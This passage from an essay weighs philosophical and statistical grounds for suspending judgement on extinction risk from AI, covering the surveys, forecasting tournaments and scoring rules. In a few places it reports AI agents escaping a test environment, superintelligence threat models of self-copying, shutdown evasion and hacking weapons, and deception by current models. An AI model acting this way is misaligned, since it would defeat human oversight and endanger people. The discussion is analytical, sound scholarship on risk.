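The philosopher Jane Friedman argues in "Suspended Judgment" (2013) that suspending judgement is more than lacking a belief, since someone who has never heard of superintelligence has no beliefs about it but hasn't suspended judgement. In "Why Suspend Judging?" (2017), Friedman ties suspension closely to inquiry, so someone who suspends judgement on a question still treats it as open. This view may go too far, since a person can suspend judgement on whether the number of stars is even without planning to find out. But it distinguishes suspending judgement from dismissing a subject.

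The computer scientist Jerry Kaplan disbelieves in extinction by AI rather than suspending judgement about it. In *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won't Kill Us All*, Mounk asked him about an incident in which AI agents escaped from a closed test environment and coordinated with one another. Kaplan called extinction by AI "a made-up risk" and compared it to the chance that aliens land tomorrow. He can't rule it out, but he thinks it improbable.

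Friedman argued in "Rational Agnosticism and Degrees of Belief" (2013) against equating suspended judgement with a credence near one-half. The blogger Scott Alexander comes close to equating them in Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, where he writes that anyone totally uncertain about a statement should give it 50 per cent. Suppose a woman has no evidence about any of ten unrelated claims about a distant planet. She suspends judgement on each, and also on whether all ten are true. If her credence in each is one-half, her credence that all ten are true is 0.5¹⁰, or about one in a thousand. So suspending judgement on a claim seems compatible with giving it a very low credence. A critic could reply that she ought to disbelieve a claim that unlikely.

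The 50 per cent rule also makes the answer depend on how one divides the question, as with Carlsmith's six steps and the four survival stories. A 50 per cent credence in extinction is an alarming opinion, amounting to an expected four billion deaths, and it isn't what people usually mean when they say they have no idea what will happen.

### Radical agnosticism

The economist Tyler Cowen takes the position furthest in Marginal Revolution's *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* (2023). He expects AI to transform the world and thinks nobody can say how. Nobody knew at the start what changes printing or fossil fuels would bring. People can forecast the short-term effects of such technologies, imperfectly, but not their medium- or long-term effects. Cowen therefore recommends "radical agnosticism", which treats every specific scenario as pretty unlikely.

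Cowen also offers an explanation of why intelligent people argue themselves into pessimism. Destroying things is easier than creating them, so a story of destruction is easy to tell, while nobody can spell out how a complicated society would adapt. The longer someone reasons about the future from a blank slate, the gloomier she becomes. If he is right, the persuasiveness of an argument for catastrophe is weak evidence that its conclusion is true. This is also a possible reply to Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, who want optimists to say how humanity will survive. A European in 1450 could not have said how her society would cope with printing, and it coped, though the adjustment involved some terrible wars.

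Despite his agnosticism, Cowen favours work on alignment, as he favours work to improve any other technology, and has funded some of it through his grant programme, Emergent Ventures. But he also wants America to "take the plunge" and develop AI. He anticipates the objection that nobody would board a plane without knowing whether it could land. He answers that staying on the ground is not an option, because the long period of stability that most Americans have known is ending anyway. He thinks AI would at least bring benefits along with the upheaval, could help against other existential risks, and might prolong American leadership. He sees no prospect of international cooperation to slow it down.

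In his reply to Cowen, Alexander defines the "safe uncertainty fallacy" as the step from "we have no idea how this will go" to "it will be fine". If astronomers saw an alien starship a hundred miles long approaching the Earth, people wouldn't know what to expect, but they wouldn't take that as a reason to relax. Past experience doesn't settle the matter either, because the answer depends on which comparison one chooses. None of a hundred major inventions has wiped out humanity, which suggests a risk of about zero. But in Alexander's telling, more intelligent human species have replaced their predecessors about a dozen times, which suggests a risk near 100 per cent.

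The criticism is partly fair. "Pretty unlikely" is a judgement of probability, and it is plausible only for scenarios as specific as an AI releasing an engineered virus in 2041. Extinction could happen in a great many such ways. If there were ten thousand separate ways, each with a chance of one in a hundred thousand, the total would be 10 per cent. Cowen's historical examples are also less reassuring than they look, because if a technology had killed everyone, nobody would be left to include it in the list.

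Cowen's better argument is that stopping AI would also have consequences nobody can foresee. That is a good reply to anyone who assumes that a pause is the safe choice, but it supports going ahead no more than it supports pausing. His case for going ahead relies on his own forecasts, including that the good will considerably outweigh the bad, and a consistent agnostic would suspend judgement on those too.

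For Our Posterity's *Response to Tyler Cowen on AI risk* objects that Cowen had also called recent AI progress unpredictable, and was wrong. It argues that the people who predicted this progress correctly are the ones now worried about control. Their success shows that AI capabilities were more predictable than Cowen thought, but it doesn't show that they can predict how AI will affect society, which Cowen thinks nobody can do.

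The philosopher David Hume offered an older argument for similar caution. He held that people learn what causes what from experience, not from reasoning alone. "A superintelligence would seek power" is a claim about cause and effect, and nobody has observed a superintelligence. The AI company Anthropic defended an empirical approach of this kind in "Core Views on AI Safety" (2023). The company stressed that the behaviour of even the next generation of systems is hard to predict, and planned research for worlds in which safety turns out to be easy, hard or nearly impossible.

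Hume's point counts equally against confidence that the risk is negligible, since that is also a claim about machines nobody has seen. For research, it favours experiments on existing systems over long chains of argument. But direct experience of a superintelligence requires building one, and Yudkowsky and Soares think there would be no second attempt.

### What a government must be able to justify

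The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor defend a narrower form of suspension in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, a 2024 essay in their newsletter AI as Normal Technology. They have no objection to forecasts of extinction as an academic exercise, and they accept that companies and other private decision makers may find them helpful. They also see nothing wrong in principle with giving a probability to a unique event. Their objection is to governments that restrict people because of such numbers. The argument runs roughly as follows:

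1. A state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject.
2. So a government that restricts AI because of a probability of extinction must be able to justify that probability to the people it restricts.
3. Nobody can justify one, because there are no comparable past events, no reliable theory, and no way to tell who is good at such forecasts.
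4. So governments should not restrict AI development on the strength of these probabilities.

Narayanan and Kapoor start from the premise that governments owe people reasons for the laws they impose. This is a familiar idea in liberal political philosophy, and John Rawls gave a well-known version of it. Narayanan and Kapoor contrast a law with a tip on a horse race, which needs no explanation because people can ignore it. They think explanation matters most when a policy imposes a heavy burden that falls unevenly. For example, a ban on open models, which anyone can download and modify, would fall on the researchers and companies that use them, and a speculative risk might not convince them that they should make the sacrifice.

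Narayanan and Kapoor also place the burden of proof on whoever wants restrictions. Forecasters might underestimate the risk as well as overestimate it, but they examine only the reasons for overestimation, because the people who want restrictions rely on high estimates. If someone called for restrictions because the risk was low, the low estimate would need the same scrutiny. This is similar to the presumption of innocence in a criminal trial. A juror can vote to acquit while thinking the defendant is probably guilty, because an acquittal means that the prosecution has not proved its case. Similarly, a legislator who puts the chance of catastrophe at 20 per cent could accept the argument and vote against a ban.

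Politicians have made similar demands for evidence. According to *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), California's governor, Gavin Newsom, and several of the state's members of Congress opposed the AI safety bill SB 1047 because it aimed at future risks that nobody had observed. Newsom vetoed the bill.

A reader's comment under the 2024 essay objects that uncertainty about existential risk is a problem for both sides. Narayanan and Kapoor write that restrictions on AI development are unnecessary and likely to increase existential risk. It is hard to see how they can justify the second claim if nobody can justify an estimate of the risk itself. They want policies that help on balance even if the risk is negligible, and the reader asks why the policies shouldn't also have to help if the risk is high.

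They could drop the claim that restrictions backfire and keep the argument from legitimacy. But a decision not to restrict AI also exposes people to something they might reasonably reject. Residents of a town can object to an experimental reactor next door without proving that it will explode. Governments already require companies to show that new medicines are safe and effective before selling them. So the argument from legitimacy works only if developing AI is more like publishing a book, which people may do unless the state shows good cause to stop them, than like selling an untested drug.

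Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly reply to this comparison that a drug company knows what it has to do, because there are established methods for clinical trials. Nobody has an equivalent trial for a superintelligence, so a duty to prove in advance that AI is safe could amount to a ban. But this only shows that either rule can settle the matter by default, since the side without the burden of proof wins if neither side can prove its case.

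The argument is much weaker against spending on research. A research programme uses taxpayers' money but doesn't forbid anyone to do anything, and Narayanan and Kapoor call for more research. Someone can accept everything they say about legitimacy and still think alignment should be the best-funded subject in computer science.

### AI as normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University published in April 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor set out the alternative to restriction that the 2024 essay promised. They treat AI as a general-purpose technology like electricity, whose effects arrive slowly because businesses and institutions need time to adapt. They call a takeover by misaligned AI a "speculative risk", meaning that we don't know whether its true probability is zero and that further research could tell us.

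Narayanan and Kapoor compare the risk of misalignment to the risk from the asteroid YR4. In early 2025 astronomers gave the asteroid about a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. Either it was on course to hit or it wasn't, and further measurements resolved the question. A 10 per cent chance of nuclear war in the next decade is different, because it mostly reflects events that haven't happened yet, and more observation will not do much to settle it. Narayanan and Kapoor think misalignment is like the asteroid because the danger depends on assumptions about how AI systems work and how people deploy them, which researchers can test. This is suspending judgement much as Friedman describes it, with the question still open and an inquiry under way.

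But Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that the scenario is implausible, because organisations give a system important work only after it has done less important work reliably. A robot that broke traffic laws because its owner wanted paperclips "as quickly as possible" would soon be taken out of service, so nobody would put a system that interprets instructions so literally in charge of anything important. The usual reply is that a sufficiently capable system could behave well until it had power. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that leading models have already shown some deception, but they consider it an engineering problem and expect advances in AI to help detect it. These are reasons to think the risk is low, so they partly suspend judgement on the scenario itself and partly disbelieve it.

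The policy question is difficult because the two views of AI call for opposite measures. If a superintelligence might escape control, it helps to have few developers and close supervision. Narayanan and Kapoor call policies of this sort nonproliferation, and they include licences for building powerful AI and bans on open models. If AI is normal technology, the same policies concentrate power in a few companies and make everyone depend on the same few models, so that one flaw affects them all. They don't think a compromise will work, and instead recommend resilience, which means improving society's capacity to cope with harm whatever its source. They sort resilience policies into four groups:

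| Policies | Examples | If a superintelligence is possible |
|---|---|---|
| Strengthening society in general | Protecting the free press and fair labour markets | Still helpful |
| Building up expertise and information | Research on AI risks, transparency rules, technical experts in government | Still helpful |
| Defences and warnings | Early warning systems, reports of accidents, protection for whistleblowers | Still helpful |
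| Spreading AI widely | Competition, open models, several regulators instead of one | May make it harder to control |

The first three groups are "no regret" policies, which Narayanan and Kapoor hope people with very different beliefs about AI can accept. They suit suspended judgement well because a government can adopt them without deciding who is right. The last group does not suit it, because someone with no view about superintelligence would have no reason to prefer spreading AI widely to restricting it. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend pursuing the policies in this last group cautiously and being ready to change course, but a government can't recall an open model once people have copied it. Someone who gives superintelligence a 20 per cent chance might reasonably object to releasing such a model, just as a developer might object to a licence.

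Their case against nonproliferation relies more on practical claims than on suspended judgement. The knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread and the cost keeps falling, so enforcement would have to become steadily harsher. *AI is not normal technology* finds the reasoning about normality faulty, because gradual early effects don't show that a technology is like earlier ones, but it accepts that the policy conclusions may be correct. The legal review Jotwell notes that the argument doesn't extend to laws against harms AI already causes, such as deepfakes.

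In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (May 2026), Narayanan and Kapoor respond to the journalist Derek Thompson, who thinks AI is abnormal enough to justify extraordinary regulation. They place interventions on a sliding scale. An intervention is more extraordinary if it acts on harms that have not yet happened, restricts people who are not directly responsible for the harm, or bypasses the normal process of government, for example through an emergency declaration. The more of these features it has, the stronger the justification it needs. Narayanan and Kapoor say precaution can sometimes be warranted.

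On this scale, they rank voluntary tests before a model's release as fairly modest, export controls on chips as modest, and licences for each new model as far more extraordinary. They think voluntary tests could give defenders time to prepare. They argue that holding back dangerous capabilities gains only a few months, because open models are only that far behind the leading ones, and that governments should use the time to protect schools, hospitals and power grids. Their historical example is software that finds security flaws automatically. It was far better at this than any human, and anyone could download it, but defenders made it one of their main tools. They admit that earlier transitions were painful, and that 15-year-olds could bring down major websites in the early days of the internet.

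This position is more flexible than the one Narayanan and Kapoor took in 2024, when they rejected restrictions on AI development outright. But it concerns people who misuse AI for cyberattacks or biological weapons, and they don't say that they now take a hostile superintelligence more seriously. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, published in September 2025, they still explained why it is hard to find middle ground between their view and *AI 2027*, a scenario in which superintelligence arrives within a few years. Their index of essays, *At a glance*, which runs to August 2026, lists the 2024 essay among the foundations of their framework. The main change is that they now put more weight on the drawbacks of restriction and the alternatives to it, and less on the quality of the forecasts.

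### Waiting for a checkpoint

Another way to suspend judgement is to say in advance what would end the suspension. Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues wrote the essay *The Illusion Of AI’s Existential Risk* in 2023 in response to the Center for AI Safety's statement. They assume for the sake of argument that superintelligence is possible, and ask what would have to happen before extinction by a rogue one deserved to be a global priority.

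They start from how one species drives another to extinction, which is by competing for resources, by hunting and over-consumption, or by changing the environment. At present AI can do none of these by itself, and each would require something people can see coming:

- AI could compete with humans for resources only if it no longer needed them. That would take an economy in which machines run the mines, shipping, power stations and chip factories. Until then a superintelligence would have reason to keep people alive, as people have reason to keep the plants that make their oxygen.
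- AI could kill people in large numbers if it had control of weapons of mass destruction. If governments start building such systems, Richards and colleagues think everyone should try to stop them, whether or not the AI is superintelligent.
- AI could damage the environment through the energy it uses, but people decide how many data centres to build.

An AI might persuade people to build the factories or hand over the weapons. Richards and colleagues reply that the way to prepare is to work on manipulation by present systems, much as companies train their staff to recognise fraudulent emails. They support some research on existential risk, particularly where it has immediate benefits. But they call extinction by rogue AI "extremely unlikely", so like Narayanan and Kapoor they combine suspending judgement with disbelief in the scenario. The checkpoints don't depend on that opinion, because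 someone with no idea how likely the scenario is could still agree to treat it as a priority once machines can run a chip factory without people.

However, the plan depends on a forecast that the warning will come before the danger, and early enough for people to act. Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct the argument and divide the checkpoints into those that come before superintelligence exists and those that come after. They think the later ones are of little use because a superintelligence could make money on financial markets, hack into weapons systems instead of waiting for access, and store copies of itself where nobody could switch them all off. In 2016 Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, asked whether people wouldn't notice what such a system was doing and turn it off, and Swoboda and colleagues answer that the system would have foreseen the attempt.

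The checkpoint that Swoboda and colleagues find more promising is the decision whether to build a superintelligence at all. The psychologist Steven Pinker advised simply not building a malevolent and all-powerful computer. For that to work, developers would have to recognise that they were about to build something dangerous, and everyone would have to agree to stop. Swoboda and colleagues doubt that either would happen. New models have shown abilities that nobody predicted, and researchers still understand little of how they work inside. When the Future of Life Institute called in 2023 for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems, none of the leading companies joined.

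This reply is strong against anyone who would wait to see how a superintelligence behaves. It is weaker against using an automated economy as the checkpoint, because superhuman planning doesn't by itself produce mines and robots, and building them takes time. If machines ran most of industry before anyone built a superintelligence, the warning would also come in time. So the disagreement is partly about which comes first. Richards and colleagues expect physical automation to take a long time because robotics advances more slowly than software, but that also makes superintelligence more likely to arrive before the checkpoint.

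Waiting for a warning suits some responses better than others. Suppose a checkpoint gives five years' notice. A government could probably pass a law in that time, so it loses little by drafting one and waiting to pass it. If alignment research takes fifteen years to produce results, it has to begin ten years before the checkpoint. Someone who wants clearer evidence before restricting anyone can therefore consistently want the research to start now.

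### Restraint about claims of general intelligence

Scientists have a professional reason to suspend judgement. The sociologist Robert Merton wrote in 1942 that organised scepticism is a norm of science, meaning that scientists withhold judgement on a claim until others have examined it by accepted standards. In *Position*, Altmeyer, Demetriou and colleagues (2024) ask AI researchers to follow this norm and stop making unsupported claims that their models show signs of artificial general intelligence.

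One study that Altmeyer and colleagues criticise is a 2023 paper in which Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark predicted the latitude and longitude of places from the numbers inside a language model. Gurnee and Tegmark used a linear probe, a simple statistical tool that looks for a pattern in those numbers, and many people took the result to mean that the model had learned a map of the world. Altmeyer and colleagues fed rough coordinates, mixed with irrelevant data, into an untrained network, and a probe still recovered a recognisable map. The comparison isn't exact, because their network received coordinates as input while the language model received only place names. But it shows that a successful probe is not enough to establish understanding.

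In their other, more telling test, they took a language model trained to classify statements from the American central bank and found that a probe could extract information about inflation from it. They then wrote sentences in the style of a central banker about rising and falling numbers of birds, which should have made no difference if the model understood the economy. The probe predicted higher inflation when the number of birds rose and lower inflation when it fell, though the effect was somewhat smaller than for sentences about prices.

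Altmeyer and colleagues add that people readily attribute human qualities to machines and notice evidence for what they already believe, and that researchers have careers and money at stake. They recommend stricter tests and clearer definitions, and they place the burden of proof on whoever claims that a model has general intelligence. They write about what existing models can do and don't discuss the probability of extinction. Their advice still matters to the argument about superintelligence, because people often cite impressive results from existing models as a reason to think human-level AI is near.

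The advice is sound for scientific papers but can mislead anyone deciding on precautions. Alexander recalls that early in the Covid-19 pandemic, doctors said there was no evidence that the virus spread between people. Nobody had yet studied whether it did, but many people took the statement to mean that it did not, and resisted quarantines. A scientist who waits for better evidence before announcing general intelligence risks only a delay in publishing, but a health official who waits may lose the weeks in which a quarantine would have worked.

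## Whether forecasts of AI danger carry information

In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, put the chance that AI causes human extinction within the next decade at more than 10 per cent (L.A. Times, *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?*, 2026). If he is right, the expected number of deaths among people now alive is more than 800 million. If the chance were one in a million, it would be 8,000. Hubinger's figure comes from his own judgement, as do the six probabilities that Carlsmith multiplied. To avoid relying on one person's judgement, others have surveyed thousands of researchers and paid forecasters to debate one another. Typical answers in these exercises range from below 0.1 per cent to about 50 per cent.

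### Asking AI researchers

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. In one question, it asks for the probability that future AI advances cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The question has no deadline and also covers futures in which everyone survives but people permanently lose power, so the answers are not comparable with Hubinger's.

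The group collected its latest answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. According to the Hungarian news site Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the median answer was 10 per cent, up from 5 per cent in 2023, and the mean was 18.3 per cent. Across three versions of the question, 51 per cent of respondents gave at least 10 per cent, and 26 per cent gave at least 25 per cent. Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, notes that the lowest quarter of answers were at or below 1 per cent, and concludes that the field can't agree on anything.

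AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who published at six leading AI venues in 2023. About 10 per cent replied, and 1,580 remained after the group removed those it had invited by mistake. So roughly 760 people put the risk at 10 per cent or more. If everyone who didn't reply would have given a lower figure, only about 4 per cent of the people invited would put the risk that high. That assumption is extreme, and most of the groups the organisers compared in the 2023 round responded at similar rates. But nobody can compare the response rates of worried and unworried researchers, because the views of those who didn't reply are unknown.

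AI Impacts' *FAQ* says the group tries to get better answers by paying respondents, having test subjects think aloud as they read the questions, and asking about some topics in several ways to see whether the wording matters. The wording does matter. In December 2024, the typical respondent gave an even chance that by 2042 machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. When the question was about machines being able to take over every occupation, the date was 2098. Occupations consist of tasks, so a gap of 56 years is hard to explain, and Portfolio reports that the people who ran the survey don't know why it is so large. Researchers whose answers depend this heavily on wording probably have no settled view for a survey to measure.

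Who answers the question matters at least as much. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports how the audience at a Harvard talk on AI and extinction answered a slightly altered version of the extinction question. Before the talk, their median answer was between 40 and 60 per cent, about ten times the median among AI researchers in 2023. People who attend such a talk are presumably more worried than most.

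For *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Müller and Bostrom surveyed four groups of people in 2012 and 2013. They asked respondents to assume that machines would one day do most human jobs as well as a typical person, and to estimate how likely the long-run result was to be an existential catastrophe.

| Group | Response rate (per cent) | Mean probability of existential catastrophe (per cent) |
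|---|---|---|
| Attendees of conferences on artificial general intelligence, hosted by the authors | 65 | 24 |
| Attendees of a conference on the philosophy of AI, organised by one of them | 49 | 18 |
| The 100 most cited AI researchers | 29 | 8 |
| Members of the Greek AI association | 10 | 6 |

The groups that knew the authors were more willing to answer and more worried. The mean for all respondents was 18 per cent. Weighting each group by the number of people invited would have lowered it to about 12 per cent.

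### Asking language models

Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 language models from 33 developers the question that 1,321 researchers had answered in 2023, in the same words. Kauk asked each model five times at every reasoning setting it offered, and also requested a 90 per cent interval and the most likely cause. The models' median answer was 10.0 per cent. The middle 90 per cent of models answered between 3.5 and 15.8 per cent, compared with 0 to 70 per cent for the middle 90 per cent of researchers. The models named loss of control over AI as the most likely cause in 88 per cent of their answers.

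Agreement among 241 experts would be impressive if each had worked alone. Averaging cancels errors that point in different directions, and with 241 independent estimates the typical error of the average is only about a fifteenth of the error of one. It does nothing about an error they all share. If a factory sets 241 thermometers against the same faulty instrument, they will agree to a fraction of a degree and all be wrong. Language models learn from much the same text, which includes the published surveys, and their developers train them in similar ways to give acceptable answers. Suppose that the errors of any two models have a correlation of 0.5, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. The number of independent estimates that would be equally informative is then

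241 ÷ (1 + 240 × 0.5) ≈ 2

Nobody has measured the real correlation. But 18 per cent of the models' explanations referred to surveys, experts or forecasters, and Kauk concludes that the answers are unlikely to be independent judgements.

Two of the results are harder to explain as copying. More expensive models gave higher estimates, rising from 7.0 per cent for a typical model at the cheapest end to 13.2 per cent at the most expensive, and longer reasoning raised the upper end of the intervals without changing the best guess. Kauk mentions that more capable models may have some information about their own abilities, but the study doesn't show this. They may simply have retained more of what people have written about the risk. Kauk suggests testing this by keeping published estimates out of the training data.

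Models could also make human opinion seem more settled than it is. A journalist who asks three chatbots for a forecast and gets 8, 10 and 12 per cent may report a consensus, and later models will be trained on the article.

### The 2022 tournament

Survey respondents can answer in seconds and lose nothing by being careless. The Forecasting Research Institute tried to get more careful forecasts through its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 89 superforecasters and 80 experts forecast threats to humanity, including AI, between June and October 2022. Superforecasters are people with outstanding records in earlier tournaments, mainly on short-term political and economic questions. Participants worked through four stages, revising their forecasts in teams and writing out their reasons. The institute gave prizes for reasons that improved other people's forecasts. According to Astral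 Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, the institute hoped that combining experts' knowledge with superforecasters' skill would lead to agreement.

The medians for AI stayed far apart, as Hadshar reports in an account co-written with the institute.

| AI causes | Group | By 2030 (per cent) | By 2050 (per cent) | By 2100 (per cent) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The death of more than 10 per cent of humanity within five years | Superforecasters | 0.01 | 0.73 | 2.13 |
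| | AI experts | 0.35 | 5 | 12 |
| Extinction, or fewer than 5,000 survivors | Superforecasters | 0.0001 | 0.03 | 0.38 |
| | AI experts | 0.02 | 1.1 | 3 |

In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that four months of discussion did little to change either side's views, although both sides had a financial incentive to share their best arguments.

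The institute couldn't pay anyone for being right about extinction by 2100. For questions that reach beyond 2030, it used reciprocal scoring, in which participants also predict each other's forecasts and earn points for accuracy. The idea is that careful people tend towards the truth, so the best way to predict their forecasts is to work out the truth oneself. The best scorers were less worried. The top fifth of the superforecasters, 16 people, had a median of 0.088 per cent for extinction by 2100, and the top fifth of the experts, only five people, had 0.24 per cent.

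Hadshar's explanation for the superforecasters' higher scores weakens the case for trusting the lower estimates. Superforecasters were better at guessing what other superforecasters would say, while both groups guessed the experts' views about equally well. Superforecasters are a small community whose members often discuss forecasts with one another, and under this rule, knowing one's friends' opinions earns points whether or not the opinions are true.

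These figures would lead a donor to different decisions. Greaves and MacAskill's guess about what $1 billion can achieve implies that AI safety work saves present lives more cheaply than bednets only if the risk is above roughly 0.3 per cent. The experts' estimate of 3 per cent is far above that threshold and the superforecasters' 0.38 per cent is slightly above it, but their top scorers' 0.088 per cent is well below it. The experts and superforecasters disagreed less about priorities than about the size of the risk. When the institute asked how they would divide an extra $10,000 among work on existential risks, both groups gave AI the largest share.

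### Why the two camps disagree

The institute ran a follow-up in April and May 2023 to find out what explained the gap. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues recruited 11 "skeptics", nine of them superforecasters, and 11 "concerned" experts recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy and people in effective altruism. Because the organisers chose people who disagreed, the size of the gap between the two groups doesn't indicate what experts in general think.

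The participants estimated the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, defined as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. After eight weeks of reading, writing and video calls, the skeptics' median had risen from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent, and the concerned participants' median had fallen from 25 to 20 per cent. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three said they did so because politicians and the public had begun to take notice after the release of GPT-4, a reason unconnected with the project.

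Misunderstanding was not the main problem, since each group could summarise the other's arguments well. Nor did the two sides expect very different things in the next few years. Rosenberg and colleagues searched for "cruxes", questions with an answer by 2030 that would change people's minds. To see how a crux works, take a skeptic who puts the risk at 1 per cent. She thinks there is a 20 per cent chance of some alarming discovery, after which she would put the risk at 3.37 per cent, and otherwise she would put it at 0.41. Her present view is the average of the two:

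0.2 × 3.37 + 0.8 × 0.41 ≈ 1

One of the best cruxes was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find systems that could copy themselves and avoid shutdown. Learning the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents only from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

Much of the disagreement was about timing. Both groups thought it about 90 per cent likely that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95 per cent of economically relevant fields. But the concerned group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the skeptics' was 2450. The two groups were much closer when they considered a longer period and a wider range of harms. The skeptics thought there was a 30 per cent chance that AI would cause at least one of several very bad outcomes within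 the next thousand years, including extinction, the loss of half the population and widespread misery. The concerned group put the chance at 40 per cent. The skeptics usually assumed that the world changes slowly and distrusted arguments with many steps. The concerned group started from the idea that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often been fatal to less intelligent ones.

A similar pattern appears in conversations where nobody is trying to reach agreement. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to extract the reasoning from interviews on Lex Fridman's podcast. They found that optimists and pessimists about existential risk disagree mainly about forecasts and what causes what, and seldom about present facts. For example, Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy agree that extinction is unacceptable and on what AI can do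 today, but disagree about how fast it will improve and whether people could recover from failures.

Evidence could in principle settle these questions. Until it does, a p(doom) figure mostly reflects how a person thinks the world works. Someone whose estimate is as low as 0.12 per cent may still take the risk seriously. Several skeptics found their own estimates worryingly high, and one wrote that a 1 per cent chance of 60 per cent of humanity dying called for the same policies as a 25 per cent chance.

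### Three routes to a probability

Narayanan and Kapoor argue in their 2024 essay for AI as Normal Technology that a forecaster has only three ways to convince a sceptic, and that all three fail for extinction by AI. Someone could reject the legitimacy argument they build on this and still accept their criticism of the forecasts.

The first way to support a forecast is to count similar cases. An insurer can estimate a driver's risk from accidents among drivers of the same age in the same city. A different comparison group might change the estimate by 20 per cent, but it would still be good enough to price a policy. Political events are harder to forecast this way. Philip Tetlock, the psychologist whose research gave superforecasters their name, defends forecasts of events such as a Greek exit from the euro, which had no exact precedent but can be counted as a failed negotiation or as a country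 leaving an international agreement. For extinction by AI, people have tried comparisons with animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents. We can't tell from any of these whether anyone will build a superintelligence or lose control of it. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that the difference between these kinds of forecast is one of degree, since no event has one correct comparison.

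The second way to forecast a danger is to calculate it from a theory. Astronomers have never seen an asteroid impact that threatened humanity, but they have observed thousands of small ones, and the relation between size and frequency lets them estimate how often large ones occur. Data from nuclear tests help establish how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky long enough to destroy world agriculture. Nobody has a comparable theory of AI. Some researchers estimate how much computing power a human-level system would need by comparing it with the brain, but these estimates don't address whether people could control such a system.

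The forecasts therefore rest on judgement. The reasons that forecasters in the tournament wrote down included AI persuading the operators of critical systems to hand over control, and AI cooling the planet because computers run faster in the cold. Narayanan and Kapoor regard these as speculation that anyone might engage in. The forecasts also vary widely. A quarter of the AI experts put the risk at 12 per cent or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave a figure at least a hundred times smaller.

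The argument against trusting any particular number is convincing. A forecast shows what the forecaster thinks, but it is evidence about AI only if her judgement tends to be accurate on questions like this one. However, the lack of a method for making these forecasts undermines a forecast of one in a million as much as one of 10 per cent, and a person who has to choose a policy will still act as if some range of probabilities were right.

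### The forecaster who never goes below 1 per cent

People trust a weather forecaster without examining her methods because they can check her record. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a record can't justify the same trust in forecasts of extinction, even if extinction were comparable to past events, because ordinary scoring barely penalizes forecasters who exaggerate small risks.

In their example, F and G each forecast a different set of events. In both sets the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and both forecasters know them all. F reports the true probabilities. G does the same, except that he says 1 per cent whenever the true figure is lower. He therefore overstates a one-in-a-million chance by a factor of ten thousand.

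The Brier score is the square of the difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. When the true probability p is below 1 per cent, G's score is worse than F's by (0.01 − p)² on average. But only one event in a hundred is that improbable, so over all events his average disadvantage is

0.01³ ÷ 3 ≈ 3.3 × 10⁻⁷

Luck moves the scores much more. Narayanan and Kapoor put the variance of the scores at about 0.1, so over N events, chance differences between the two averages have a typical size of √(0.1/N). For that to shrink to the size of G's disadvantage,

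N = 0.1 ÷ (3.3 × 10⁻⁷)² ≈ 9 × 10¹¹

or about a trillion forecasts. The logarithmic score depends on the logarithm of the probability that a forecaster gave to what actually happened, and it is more sensitive to small probabilities. G's average disadvantage is then about 0.01² ÷ 4, or 2.5 × 10⁻⁵, and the same calculation gives about 160 million. Narayanan and Kapoor, who ask for a 95 per cent chance that F comes out ahead, put the orders of magnitude at a hundred million for the logarithmic score and a trillion for the Brier score. They call the fault "empirically undetectable".

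That conclusion depends heavily on the set-up. If F and G forecast the same events, a surprising outcome affects both scores at once, and most of the luck cancels. About 100,000 forecasts are then enough under either score. That is still far too many in practice, since the whole tournament had 172 questions, but most of the remaining difficulty arises because 99 in every 100 questions are about events that G judges perfectly. If G were asked only about events with a true probability of around one in a million, he would say 1 per cent each time. If he were right, there would be a 95 per cent chance that at least one of 300 such events would happen, so if none did, that would be strong evidence against him.

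A tournament on rare events could therefore expose people who exaggerate small risks. But it wouldn't show whether people who are good at estimating the chance of a dam failure or a coup are also good at estimating the risk from superintelligence. So the lack of comparable cases is the more serious objection, and better scoring can't remove it.

Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that scoring rules push estimates up. Under the logarithmic score, a forecaster who assigns zero probability to an event that then happens gets an infinite penalty, so someone who is unsure has reason to choose the higher end of her range. Suppose she thinks the risk is equally likely to be 2 per cent or one in a million. She gets the best expected score by reporting the average, about 1 per cent. This is the correct figure for calculating expected value, but a reader may wrongly take it to mean that she thinks the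 risk is about 1 per cent.

### Who gives the forecasts

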